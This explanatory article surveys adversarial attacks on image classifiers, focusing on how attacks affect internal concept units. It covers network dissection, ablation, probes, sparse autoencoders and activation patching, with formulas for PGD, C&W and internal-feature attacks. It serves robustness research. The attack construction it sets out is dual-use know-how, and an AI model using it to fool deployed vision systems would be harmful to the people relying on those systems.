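# Adversarial attacks on the internal concept units of classifiers, and what they show about robustness

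## What is a concept unit, and what does it mean to attack one?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to a picture that makes the classifier return a wrong label, though the picture looks the same to a person. Most research on these attacks studies the input pixels and the output label. A smaller body of work studies the components inside the network. In a network that sorts photographs into scenes such as "ski resort" or "bedroom", some components respond to snow, beds or people's heads, although nobody labelled these things during training. The network depends on a handful of such components for each scene. An attack can disturb them as a side effect of changing the label, or it can target them directly.

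A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function, usually one that turns negative values into zero. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. The network's answer is the class with the highest number. The layers between the pixels and the logits are called hidden layers.

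Most studies of concept units use convolutional networks, whose hidden layers consist largely of filters. A filter applies the same small set of weights at every position, so its output is a coarse map of where some pattern occurs in the image. A *unit* is one such filter, or a single neuron in a layer without spatial layout, and its output on a given image is its *activation*. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels a large set of examples correctly, but it doesn't assign a role to any unit. A unit whose activation nevertheless matches something people can name is a *concept unit*.

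### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the first adversarial examples for deep image classifiers. They searched for the smallest change that would move a correctly classified image to a label of their choice, and for every image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. In one illustration, the altered pictures showed unrelated things, but the network labelled them all "ostrich". Some altered images also fooled other models, which is called *transfer*. Among their classifiers of handwritten digits, images altered to fool one model also fooled a second between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of networks,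 which lets thousands of tiny pixel changes, each in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the score.

Any attack of this kind needs a definition of a "small" change. The *perturbation budget* is the largest change to the input that the attacker may make, measured by a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, and L0 counts how many pixels differ. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (Kumari, Singh and colleagues, 2019), for example, sets an L∞ budget of 8/255 for small colour photographs, which lets every pixel value move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Norms are convenient, but none of them tracks human perception exactly, so a result under one budget is weak evidence about another.

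Two attacks recur throughout this literature. *Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, starts from an image $x$ with true label $y$ and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which grows as the network gives less weight to the correct label. Its gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ then brings any pixel that exceeds the budget back within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will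 seldom do much better than PGD. They also used PGD in a defence, *adversarial training*, in which the network trains on adversarial images that PGD generates against it at each step.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fixed the target label instead of the budget and looked for the smallest change that reaches it. In its L2 version the *C&W attack* minimises

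$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image, $Z$ the logits and $t$ the target class. The second term shrinks as the target's logit overtakes all the others, and $\kappa$ sets how wide a lead the attacker asks for. A search over the constant $c$ balances a small change against a successful one. Both PGD and C&W are *output attacks*: the quantity they optimise depends on the final scores alone, and hidden activations enter only as steps in the calculation.

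### How network dissection labels a unit

Before researchers can say that an attack changes "the snow unit", they must establish that a unit matches snow. The usual method is *network dissection*. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied it to VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into the 365 scene categories of the Places365 dataset. The last of its 13 convolutional layers has 512 units, each of which produces a 14 by 14 map of activations.

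The procedure begins by running held-out images through the network and recording the activation of each unit $u$ at every position. For each unit it then finds the threshold $t_u$ that only the top 1% of those activations exceed. The region of an image where the unit rises above its threshold, enlarged to the resolution of the image, counts as the region where the unit is active. A separate segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to each kind of object, part, material or colour, supplies the comparison. For each of 1,825 candidate concepts, the method computes the *intersection over union*, or IoU:

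$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{P\left[s_c(x,p) \wedge a_u(x,p) > t_u\right]}{P\left[s_c(x,p) \vee a_u(x,p) > t_u\right]}$$

The numerator is the share of all positions $p$ in all images $x$ where the segmentation model marks concept $c$ and the unit is active. The denominator is the share where at least one of the two holds. The unit is named after the concept with the highest score. Because every unit gets a name this way, however weak the match, Bau and colleagues excluded units with a best score under 4% from their catalogue of detectors. The remaining units in the last layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

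Unit 150 matched airplanes. Places365 has no airplane label, only labels for scenes where airplanes are likely to appear, such as "airfield" and "hangar", and many pictures of those scenes contain none. The unit's IoU with airplane regions was 9.0%. Every unit is defined as active on 1% of positions, so for a concept that fills 5% of the image area, even a perfectly placed unit could score no more than 20%. The segmentation model is also imperfect, with a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects in its own evaluation. Bau and colleagues ran a second test without segmentation, using ImageNet, a separate collection of labelled object photographs. They classified an image as an airplane whenever the unit's peak activation exceeded 23.4. This rule reached 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The result is good evidence that the unit carries information about airplanes, though later work disputes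 how far such labels describe everything a unit responds to.

An older version of the method, described in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), gives scores that are not directly comparable with these. It used mostly hand-drawn pixel labels for 1,197 concepts instead of a segmentation model, and set the activation threshold at the top 0.5%. Raters judged whether the labels it gave to units fitted the images that activated those units most strongly. In the last convolutional layer of a smaller network, they accepted 71% of these labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

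### Removing units from a scene classifier

A match between a unit and a concept does not establish that the network uses the unit. Bau and colleagues tested this by ablation in 2020. They set the output of chosen units in the last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining the network or changing anything else. For each scene, they measured how well the network could still tell that scene from all the others, in a balanced test where chance is 50%. To choose the units, they removed each one individually and ranked them by how much this hurt performance on training images. They then measured the effect of removing groups of units on held-out images.

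| Units left in the last convolutional layer | "Ski resort" against all other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | not reported |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing them, under 1% of the layer, eliminated more than half of the network's advantage over guessing. Removing the top 20 eliminated almost all of its ability to recognise ski resorts but barely changed its accuracy over all scenes. Keeping only those 20 units preserved most of the ability. Averaged over the 365 scenes, removing each scene's top 20 units left 53.0% accuracy, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

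This ranking gives an attacker a short list of targets. An attacker might make the classifier mistake a ski resort for a bedroom by lowering the activations of a few units that support "ski resort" and raising those of a few that support "bedroom". The C&W attack that Bau and colleagues examined did shift such units. The attacker doesn't need the units' concept labels, because the units were ranked only by how much they affected accuracy, but the labels help people understand the attack. The units that ranked in the top four for many scenes also tended to match their concepts best, so an attack on a well-labelled unit may disturb several classes at once.

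Ablation sets a unit to zero everywhere, a drastic change imposed from outside the network with no perturbation budget. The experiment shows that the classifier fails when these units are turned off, but not whether an attack could turn them off with an invisible change to the pixels.

### Single units, concept directions and sparse features

The case for attacking single units also assumes that concepts are located in single units, and early evidence suggested otherwise. Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated individual units, did the same for random weighted combinations of units, and found the two sets equally meaningful to the eye. Bau and colleagues tested this numerically in the 2017 version of network dissection. They applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units, which mixes the units but loses no information, so a network that undoes the rotation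 afterwards gives the same answers. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so concepts do align with individual units to some degree. This is the better evidence, because it scores every unit against labelled regions instead of relying on an impression of a few top images.

A single unit is seldom enough to represent a concept, though. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) trained weighted combinations of units to pick out concepts and compared each with the best single unit. The combinations did better on average, by a factor of up to four for colours. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, accuracy at recognising most categories of concept kept rising until the combination included about 50 units. Many units also helped represent several concepts. An attacker who lowers the activation of only the best snow unit may leave much of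 the network's information about snow in place.

A weighted combination of this sort is a *concept direction*. If one pictures the activations of a layer as a point in a space with one axis per unit, a unit is an axis and a concept direction is an arrow that may lean along many axes. The standard way to find one is due to Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They gathered images of a concept, such as stripes, together with random images, and trained a linear classifier, or *linear probe*, to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The arrow perpendicular to the dividing surface is the direction $v$. The sensitivity of a class to the concept is then the rate at which the logit $h_k$ of class $k$ rises as the activations $f(x)$ move along that arrow:

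$$S = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

For stripes, the number was positive for most zebra images, as one would expect. But the direction is an estimate and can be a bad one. Training a probe to separate random images from other random images also produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts with consistent results. *α-TCAV* (2026) therefore treats the direction as a random quantity that varies with the sample of images. Even without this noise, the direction can be wrong, because a probe is trained to find whatever best separates the two sets of images, which may not be the direction along which the concept varies. In controlled tests with a known concept direction, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that the direction from a common type of probe differed considerably from the true one. An attack along such a direction could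 change the probe's output while barely changing the concept.

*Sparse autoencoders* dispense with the list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rewrite the activations of a layer as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, applied to image models, an activation vector $a$ becomes

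$$f(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f(a) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

where ReLU is the function that sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the error between $a$ and its reconstruction $\hat{a}$, plus a penalty on the total size of the features that pushes most of them to zero. People inspect the features afterwards and name them. One of the 24,576 features that Stevens and colleagues extracted from CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with text, responded to crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes alike.

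Researchers use this extra machinery because many units, especially in newer architectures, respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures this problem with a score that approaches 1 when all the images that activate a neuron resemble one another. In each layer of CLIP that the paper examines, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best feature of an autoencoder with no more features than the layer had neurons scored at least 0.57, and with 64 times as many features the best score reached 1.00. These scores cover only the best neurons and features, not typical ones, but they suggest that the airplane unit of a convolutional scene classifier is not representative of the units in a model like CLIP.

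For an attacker, lowering a unit, moving against a concept direction and suppressing a sparse feature all mean pushing the same activations in a particular direction. This is true even of sparse features, because the classifier never runs the autoencoder and each feature corresponds to a direction in the original layer. The three attacks differ in how many units they involve and in how well the chosen direction captures the concept.

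### Three procedures that share a name

Researchers use phrases such as "attack on internal features" for three procedures, which differ in what the attacker changes, what the attacker optimises, and what access the attacker needs.

One kind of attack on concept units is an ordinary attack on the classifier's output, studied through its effect on hidden activations. An investigator makes an adversarial image with PGD or C&W, runs the original and the altered image through the network, and compares the activations. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studied attacks this way and described how they reduce support for the true label and increase support for the target label. Applied to units, *suppression* means lowering the activations of those that support the correct class, and *promotion* means raising the activations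 of those that support a wrong one. Because the weights are fixed, the logits cannot change unless the activations that feed them change, so the comparison is informative only if it shows which units change and whether they are the few that matter for the class.

The access needed depends on whether someone is attacking the network or studying the attack. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where a user can only submit inputs and read outputs, from white-box access to weights, activations and gradients. PGD and C&W in their usual form need gradients, so they require white-box access. An attacker without it can build the image on a substitute model and rely on the attack transferring to the target, or use slower methods that need only the target's outputs. To see the effect on concept units, an investigator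 must be able to read the attacked network's activations, whichever method the attacker used.

An *internal-feature attack* also changes only pixels, within the same sort of budget, but its objective contains hidden activations. In the simplest case the attacker maximises the activations of a set $P$ of units to promote, minus those of a set $S$ to suppress:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{u \in P} a_u(x+\delta) - \sum_{u \in S} a_u(x+\delta)$$

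For a concept direction, the projection of the activations onto $v$ replaces the sums. PGD can solve either problem with only a change of objective. The attacker needs the activations, their gradients with respect to the pixels, and a way to choose the units, by dissection, ablation or a probe. All of these can come from a substitute model if the resulting image transfers. The attacker then submits the image to the real system, as in any output attack. The label may or may not change, because the objective doesn't include it.

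In *activation editing*, someone overwrites the hidden activations while the network runs and leaves the image unchanged. The ablation of the ski resort units was one example. In another, Stevens and colleagues reduce one sparse feature, convert the features back into activations, add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and let the rest of the model run. Editing requires the most access, because the editor must be able to change the computation as well as read it. Casper and colleagues list attacks on a model's hidden layers among the techniques that need white-box access, or an arrangement that lets an outsider run any process on the model without copying its weights. Anyone with that much control over a deployed classifier could simply replace the label, so activation editing is mainly useful in experiments to find out what a unit does.

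Kumari and colleagues combined editing with an internal-feature attack. They first searched for a small change to a hidden layer's activations that would alter the label, then for a change to the pixels that would bring the layer as close as possible to the edited state. They limited the edits in proportion to the average shift that adversarial images cause in that layer. Under this limit, adversarially trained networks withstood attacks on their pixels better than edits to their hidden layers. However, an edit can put a layer into a state that no image within the pixel budget produces, so the weakness they measured in the hidden layers is larger than the weakness an attacker could exploit with an image.

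## What does an ordinary pixel attack do to concept units?

Bau and colleagues began with a photograph that their scene classifier correctly labelled "ski resort". They used the C&W attack to find a small change to the pixels that turned the label into "bedroom", though the photograph looked the same. This is an output attack, so its objective included no term for snow, beds or any hidden unit.

They then ran both photographs through the network and recorded how peak activation, the highest value anywhere on a unit's map, changed in the last convolutional layer for the four units most important for "ski resort" and the four most important for "bedroom". Peak activation fell for the ski resort units, which match snow, mountains, houses and trees. It rose for the bedroom units, which match beds, people's heads and sofas, at places in the photograph where no such object existed.

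To see whether this was typical, they attacked 1,000 images toward various wrong classes. On average, the units that changed most were the few that mattered most to the source or target class. This is good evidence that the change is uneven, but weaker evidence that the attack suppresses the source class's units and promotes the target's, because the average uses the absolute size of each change and so doesn't distinguish rises from falls. The evidence for direction comes from the ski resort example. The measure also ignores each unit's usual range. A unit that often reaches an activation of 100 can move further than one that seldom passes 5, and units with a wide range may also be the ones that matter most to a class.

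### Suppression and promotion in the pixels

Xu and colleagues first measured suppression and promotion in the logits: how much the perturbation in each part of an image lowers the score of the true class and raises that of the target. They divided ImageNet photographs into squares of 13 by 13 pixels, removed the perturbation from one square at a time, and recorded how the logits changed. For an adversarial image $x'$ with true class $y$ and target class $t$, and with $\delta_i$ as the perturbation inside square $i$, they computed

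$$d_{y,i} = \max\{Z(x'-\delta_i)_y - Z(x')_y,\ \xi\}, \qquad d_{t,i} = \max\{Z(x')_t - Z(x'-\delta_i)_t,\ \xi\}$$

where $Z$ stands for the logits and $\xi$ is a small positive number that keeps both quantities above zero. The first quantity is the amount by which the square's perturbation suppresses the true class, and the second is the amount by which it promotes the target. The *promotion-suppression ratio* compares them:

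$$r_i = \log_2\left(d_{t,i}/d_{y,i}\right)$$

A perturbation with a ratio above 1 is promotion-dominated, meaning it raises the target's logit by more than twice as much as it lowers the true class's logit. A perturbation with a ratio below −1 is suppression-dominated, and one with a ratio between −1 and 1 is balanced. Suppose removing one square's perturbation lowers the target's logit by 2 and raises the true class's logit by 0.5. The ratio is $\log_2 4 = 2$, so the square is promotion-dominated.

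The promotion-suppression ratio describes pixels and logits, not hidden units, although Xu and colleagues also use the words "promotion" and "suppression" in their study of units. When a badger image was attacked to be classified as "computer", the changes in most squares of the image mainly promoted the target class. Xu and colleagues also attacked one photograph of a Japanese spaniel twice, first toward "acoustic guitar" and then toward "desktop computer". The squares where promotion dominated were in different parts of the picture for each target.

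Xu and colleagues compared these locations with *class activation maps*, heat maps of the regions that count most toward a given class. Suppression-dominated squares tended to lie in regions that supported the true class, and promotion-dominated squares in regions that supported the target. If suppression were enough, an attack restricted to the regions that support the true class should still need little distortion. They tested this on an image of a flatworm with the target "knot", and the restricted attack needed far more distortion, up to 1.2 in a single square compared with 0.25 for the unrestricted attack.

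Another of their experiments makes it unlikely that the attack needed larger changes just because it had fewer pixels to work with. On 5,000 images, they dropped the squares that contributed least to the logit changes and repeated the attacks on the rest. With C&W on one ResNet classifier, the number of altered pixel values fell from about 268,000 to 21,000, while the total L2 distortion rose only from 0.697 to 0.727 and every attack still succeeded. The location of the permitted pixels therefore matters more than their number. The flatworm is only one example, however, and the attack was targeted. An attacker who would accept any wrong label doesn't need to promote a chosen class and might succeed through suppression alone.

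### Which units are most sensitive to an attack

For hidden units, Xu and colleagues used ResNet-152, a classifier with 152 layers, and made adversarial images with an untargeted version of PGD, which accepts any wrong label. They used the images and hand-drawn concept labels from the original version of network dissection. For each unit $k$, they marked the region $M_k(x)$ where the activation exceeded a threshold set at the unit's top 5%, and defined the unit's sensitivity as

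$$v(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert M_k(x) - M_k(x') \rVert_2\right]$$

Each map contains only ones and zeros, so the norm is the square root of the number of positions that switch on or off under attack. A unit is sensitive if its active region appears, disappears or moves, regardless of how much the underlying activation changes. This avoids the range problem in Bau and colleagues' measure.

They then asked whether sensitive units match concepts better than other units. They scored each unit by its IoU averaged over all concepts, added up the scores of the $N$ most sensitive units in a layer, and compared the sum with the sums for groups of $N$ randomly chosen units. In most comparisons, fewer than 5% of the random groups scored as high. The link between sensitivity and concept matching grew stronger as $N$ rose from 10 to 100, and was stronger in the two deep layers they tested than in the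 two shallow ones. Most of the 100 most sensitive units were interpretable, though the ten most sensitive were not necessarily the ten that matched concepts best.

Among these 100, the concept units in the shallow layers mostly matched colours and textures, while the deep layers had more units for objects and parts. In an attack from "table lamp" to "studio couch", a shallow unit for orange became less active. In the last layer, the lamp unit became less active and a sofa unit became more active. In an attack from "airliner" to "seashore", the shallow unit for blue hardly changed, because the sky behind an airliner and the sea are both blue and changing the unit would not have helped the attack. In the last layer, the airplane unit became less active and a beach unit became more active.

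The comparison between layers is less certain than the link itself, because 100 units make up 39% of the shallowest layer, which has 256 units, but under 5% of the deepest, which has 2,048. The same $N$ is therefore a much stricter cutoff in the deepest layer. A small p-value is evidence that the link isn't due to chance, but it doesn't measure the share of the attack's effect that passes through interpretable units.

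### What activates a concept unit in an attacked image

In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017), Dong, Su and colleagues started from individual units and looked for the attacked images that activate each one most, whereas the examples so far follow individual images through the network. They made ten adversarial versions of each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, each aimed at a different one of the ten classes to which the networks gave the lowest probabilities. They optimised each image against AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together. For every unit, they then collected the 1% of real images and the 1% of adversarial images that activated it most.

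Unit 147 in the last pooling layer of VGG-16 appeared to detect bird heads in real photographs. The adversarial images that activated it most strongly showed many different objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds. Attacked photographs of actual birds did not activate it.

To check whether this was general, Dong and colleagues compared the classes of the real images that activated each unit with those of the adversarial images that activated it. They labelled the adversarial images in two ways, by the original class, which describes what the picture shows, and by the target class the attacker chose. Related classes, such as two breeds of dog, counted as partial matches. For units that respond to a broad range of classes, the original classes matched fairly well. The more narrowly a unit specialised in related classes, the worse the original classes matched and the better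 the target classes did. The target classes therefore matched best for the most specialised units, which include the clearest concept units.

Dong and colleagues also measured how far the attack moves an image's representation across the whole last convolutional layer. Depending on the network, adversarial images were on average 1.07 to 1.34 times as far from real images of their original class as those real images were from one another. Their distance to real images of the target class was 0.73 to 0.80 times the usual distance between the two classes. The attack therefore moves the representation part of the way to the target class without making it typical of that class.

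Dong and colleagues concluded that concept units do not truly detect objects. That claim goes further than their experiment supports, because a detector can work on ordinary photographs and still fail on images built to defeat the network. They also retrained the networks on adversarial images, adding a penalty on the distance between the clean and attacked representations in the last convolutional layer. Afterwards, the units' responses to attacked images matched what the pictures showed much better. VGG-16's accuracy on the adversarial set rose from 0.3% to 45.7%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 68.2% to 62.8%. But they had built that adversarial set to fool the original networks, so part of the improvement may be only because the old perturbations no longer fit the new weights.

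Features already in the pictures may also contribute to the false response. In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) trained a linear classifier to recognise regions that contain birds from the activations of VGG-19, then used PGD to make photographs of other things look like birds to the network. Their bird classifier tended to highlight pointed shapes. In a picture of a coffee mug, where most shapes are round, it picked out the only pointed one. They then attacked 300 images, trained a second classifier on the regions that the first one highlighted, and used it to locate real birds. It succeeded on 64.3% of images, compared with 70.1% for the first classifier. Some of this agreement is built into the procedure, because the first classifier chose the second one's training regions. The finding about pointed shapes is interesting, but it is based on visual inspection.

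### How concentrated the change is

If almost all of the change occurred in a few units, an investigator could describe an attack as a short list of concepts. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) provide the best figures on how concentrated the change is, though for directions instead of single units. They attacked photographs from eight ImageNet classes on five convolutional networks, using PGD, C&W and BIM, a close relative of PGD. These attacks produced 42,000 images. The team also tested adversarial patches, which are visible stickers that alter only one part of a picture.

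In every network, the activations for attacked and original images grew further apart with depth, and the gap widened faster than linearly. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell to nearly 0.2 in the last layers of two networks under BIM and PGD. The C&W attack, which makes smaller perturbations, usually disturbed the layers less.

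To see what had changed, Mikriukov and colleagues broke the activations of a deep layer down into a few recurring patterns. They treated each pattern as a concept and judged its meaning from the image regions where it was strong. In one example, they used photographs of fire trucks attacked so that the classifier would label them taxis. A pattern for windshields highlighted different areas after the attack, and a pattern for the bottom of the driver's cabin dropped from first to third in importance. Under BIM, a new pattern appeared that corresponded to nothing recognisable. A study that looks only at labelled units would therefore miss some of what an attack adds to a layer.

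They then used principal component analysis to examine the change in activations, meaning the attacked activations minus the original ones. This method ranks directions by how much a set of vectors varies along them. For the three pixel attacks, half of the variance lay along between 1.3% of a layer's directions (about 27 of 2,048, for C&W on ResNet50) and 11.5% (about 59 of 512, for PGD on ResNet18). Accounting for 90% of the variance took between 12% and 58% of the directions. Much of the change is therefore concentrated in relatively few directions, while the rest is spread over many more. Each direction can mix many units, so a change along a few directions may still affect most of the layer.

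These figures lack a baseline. Some units' activations differ more than others' between any two sets of photographs. Running the same calculation on clean pictures of fire trucks and taxis would show how much of the concentration is specific to attacks.

### Vision transformers

The networks described so far in this section are convolutional. Many newer image models are *vision transformers*, which cut an image into patches, represent each patch as a vector called a token, and let the tokens exchange information in every layer. An extra class token collects the information that determines the label.

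Preliminary experiments with linear probes suggest that concepts change in the late layers of these models too. In a fruit and vegetable classifier built on CLIP's vision transformer, a few steps of a gradient attack changed the label of a lemon image to "tomato". In the last layer, the output of the probe for an oval shape fell during the attack and that of the probe for a sphere rose. In the first and middle layers, the sphere probe's output hardly changed. When the attack instead changed the label from "lemon" to "banana", the output of the probe for yellow stayed constant in every layer examined, as the blue unit did in the airliner attack. The evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of images, and the probes may not measure the concepts they are named after. The sphere probe was also less accurate in early layers, so its output may have stayed stable there only because it had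 little to detect.

In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence on depth with 500 attacked images. They altered each image so that its final representation in a 12-layer transformer matched that of another picture, the target. The class tokens of the original and attacked images stayed close in layers 0 to 2, drifted apart in layers 3 to 8, and diverged sharply in layers 9 to 11, where the attacked images' tokens also moved toward the target's. Because this attack targets internal features, the result is only indirect evidence about attacks on the output.

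Islam and colleagues estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying its activation by the gradient, then looked for neurons that ranked near the top on attacked images but not on clean ones. When they set the cutoff at the top 2% of neurons, the share of these "adversarial neurons" stayed low in the early layers, peaked at 60% to 70% in the later ones and dropped sharply near the end. Comparing rankings shows that different neurons become important under attack, but not how much they change or what concepts they match.

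*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that sparse features cover concepts ten times better than CLIP's original neurons, so named concepts are easier to find in them. A natural next step would be to repeat the ski resort analysis on sparse features, comparing which ones rise and fall under an output attack. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse features on clean and altered photographs, but uses blur and random noise instead of an attack. Fine-tuning on blurred photographs improved accuracy on new ones while leaving the similarity of the features almost unchanged, so accuracy can improve without an obvious change in sparse features.

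Research on *superposition* gives a reason to expect a more diffuse pattern. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions overlap and activating one partly activates others. In the toy models of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), clean inputs activated relatively few features, while adversarial inputs activated many overlapping ones. In robust models, both kinds of input activated relatively few. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extends the argument to vision transformers. It claims that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that every attack depends on it. So the increase with depth appears to hold in transformers, but no comparable experiment has established that an output attack on a transformer concentrates on a few named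 concepts.

### Restoring the clean values

When an attack changes a class's score, the units that matter for that class should change too. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) examines airplane images attacked so that the classifier labels them as birds. The measured strengths of the concepts "Body" and "Sky" differed most between the original and attacked images, and the paper infers that the classifier relies heavily on both. The differences alone don't establish this, because a concept can shift along with the label without producing the error.

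The ski resort example is stronger because ablation had already shown that its units matter on clean images, but the other 504 units in the layer could still be responsible. Suppose that eight concept units each change by 10, the rest each change by 0.5, and the "bedroom" score rises in proportion to the total change. The eight then contribute 80 to that total and the rest contribute 252. Someone who looked only for the largest changes would find the eight and miss most of the effect. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same argument about pixels, explaining how thousands of tiny changes add up.

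The way to find out is *activation patching*, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as overwriting activations in one run of a network with values saved from a run on a different input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that the method works at any scale from whole layers down to individual neurons. Here the investigator would run the original image $x$, save the activations of a chosen set of units $U$, and insert them while the network processes the attacked image $x+\delta$:

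$$\hat{a}_u = \begin{cases} a_u(x) & \text{if } u \in U \\ a_u(x+\delta) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The later layers then compute a label from this mixture. For the ski resort attack, a full test would need several versions:

| Image | Values overwritten in the last convolutional layer | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | Clean values for all 512 units | The label must return; this checks the procedure |
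| Attacked | Clean values for the 8 concept units | If the label returns, the other 504 changes are not enough to cause the error |
| Attacked | Clean values for 8 other units that changed by similar amounts | How much of the effect any 8 such units would have |
| Original | Attacked values for the 8 concept units | If the label becomes "bedroom", these 8 changes are enough to cause the error |

The test needs both directions because a network can contain redundancy. If changing either the eight units or the remaining units is sufficient to cause the error, restoring only the eight would leave the label wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that activations can likewise be sufficient to restore correct behaviour without being necessary for it. Restoring the four ski resort units and the four bedroom units separately would also show whether suppression or promotion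 matters more.

Neither Bau and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report such a test. Xu and colleagues masked sensitive units as a possible defence, but masking sets a unit to zero, so it cannot restore a snow unit that the attack has lowered. Experiments on other problems show how the results might look. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) applies patching to inputs whose predicted class had changed. Restoring the whole output of a block returned the original prediction every time. Restoring only one branch of the network often corrected new errors too, but the paper does not call either branch dominant, because success with one doesn't rule out success with the other.

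The result also depends on the layer at which one restores the values. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers trained to count objects. In an altered version of one three-object image, restoring the clean token for a rectangle raised the count from 1 to 2, but only in two of the later layers, and it never recovered the full count. A single failed restoration therefore would not rule out that a group of concept units contributed to the error, and after a partial success, other causes could still be involved.

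Masking pixels can also restore the original label. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) describes a method that learns a mask over the image regions most responsible for a label. Applying these masks to 5,000 adversarial images restored the network's original label 40.64% of the time. However, masking pixels changes everything downstream at once, so it cannot separate the snow unit's effect from that of its neighbours.

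In the transformer experiments, Islam and colleagues multiplied the activations of their adversarial neurons by 0.1. Accuracy on images attacked with 100 steps of PGD rose from 11.7% to 71.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 88.0% to 85.7%. Damping neurons in the first layer alone was enough for high accuracy, but damping only the last few layers, where the attack changes activations most, left accuracy near zero. This is evidence against the assumption that the best places to intervene are those with the largest changes. However, damping, like masking, can weaken promoted neurons but can't revive suppressed ones, so restoring clean values in the late layers might still work.

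Mikriukov and colleagues came closest to the last row of the table. They extracted three directions from the change that an attack produced in a deep layer, then added the change along one direction at a time to the original image's activations. One or two of the directions were usually enough to raise confidence in the target class and lower confidence in the true one, though more slowly than the full change did. A third direction often supported the original class. Attacks toward the same target shared similar directions, whichever class they started from. This may be partly because the method used to find the directions keeps only increases in activation, so it misses what the attack suppresses. Mikriukov and colleagues also did not match the directions to named concepts. Their result therefore supports the idea that a small part of the internal change can reproduce an attack, but not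 that this part consists of units for beds, sofas or snow.

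## How is an attack on chosen internal units constructed?

The C&W attack on the ski resort photograph moved the snow and bed units only because the label depends on them. An internal-feature attack puts them in the objective. With $S$ as the units that support "ski resort" and $P$ as those that support "bedroom", the general version gives each unit a positive weight $w_u$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(x+\delta), \qquad J(x') = \sum_{u \in P} w_u\, a_u(x') - \sum_{u \in S} w_u\, a_u(x')$$

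where $\delta$ is the change to the pixels and $\varepsilon$ the budget. With equal weights, units with a wide range of activations would dominate the sum, whether or not they matter most to the label. The attacker can divide each activation by the unit's usual range, or weight each unit by its estimated effect on the class scores, known as its attribution.

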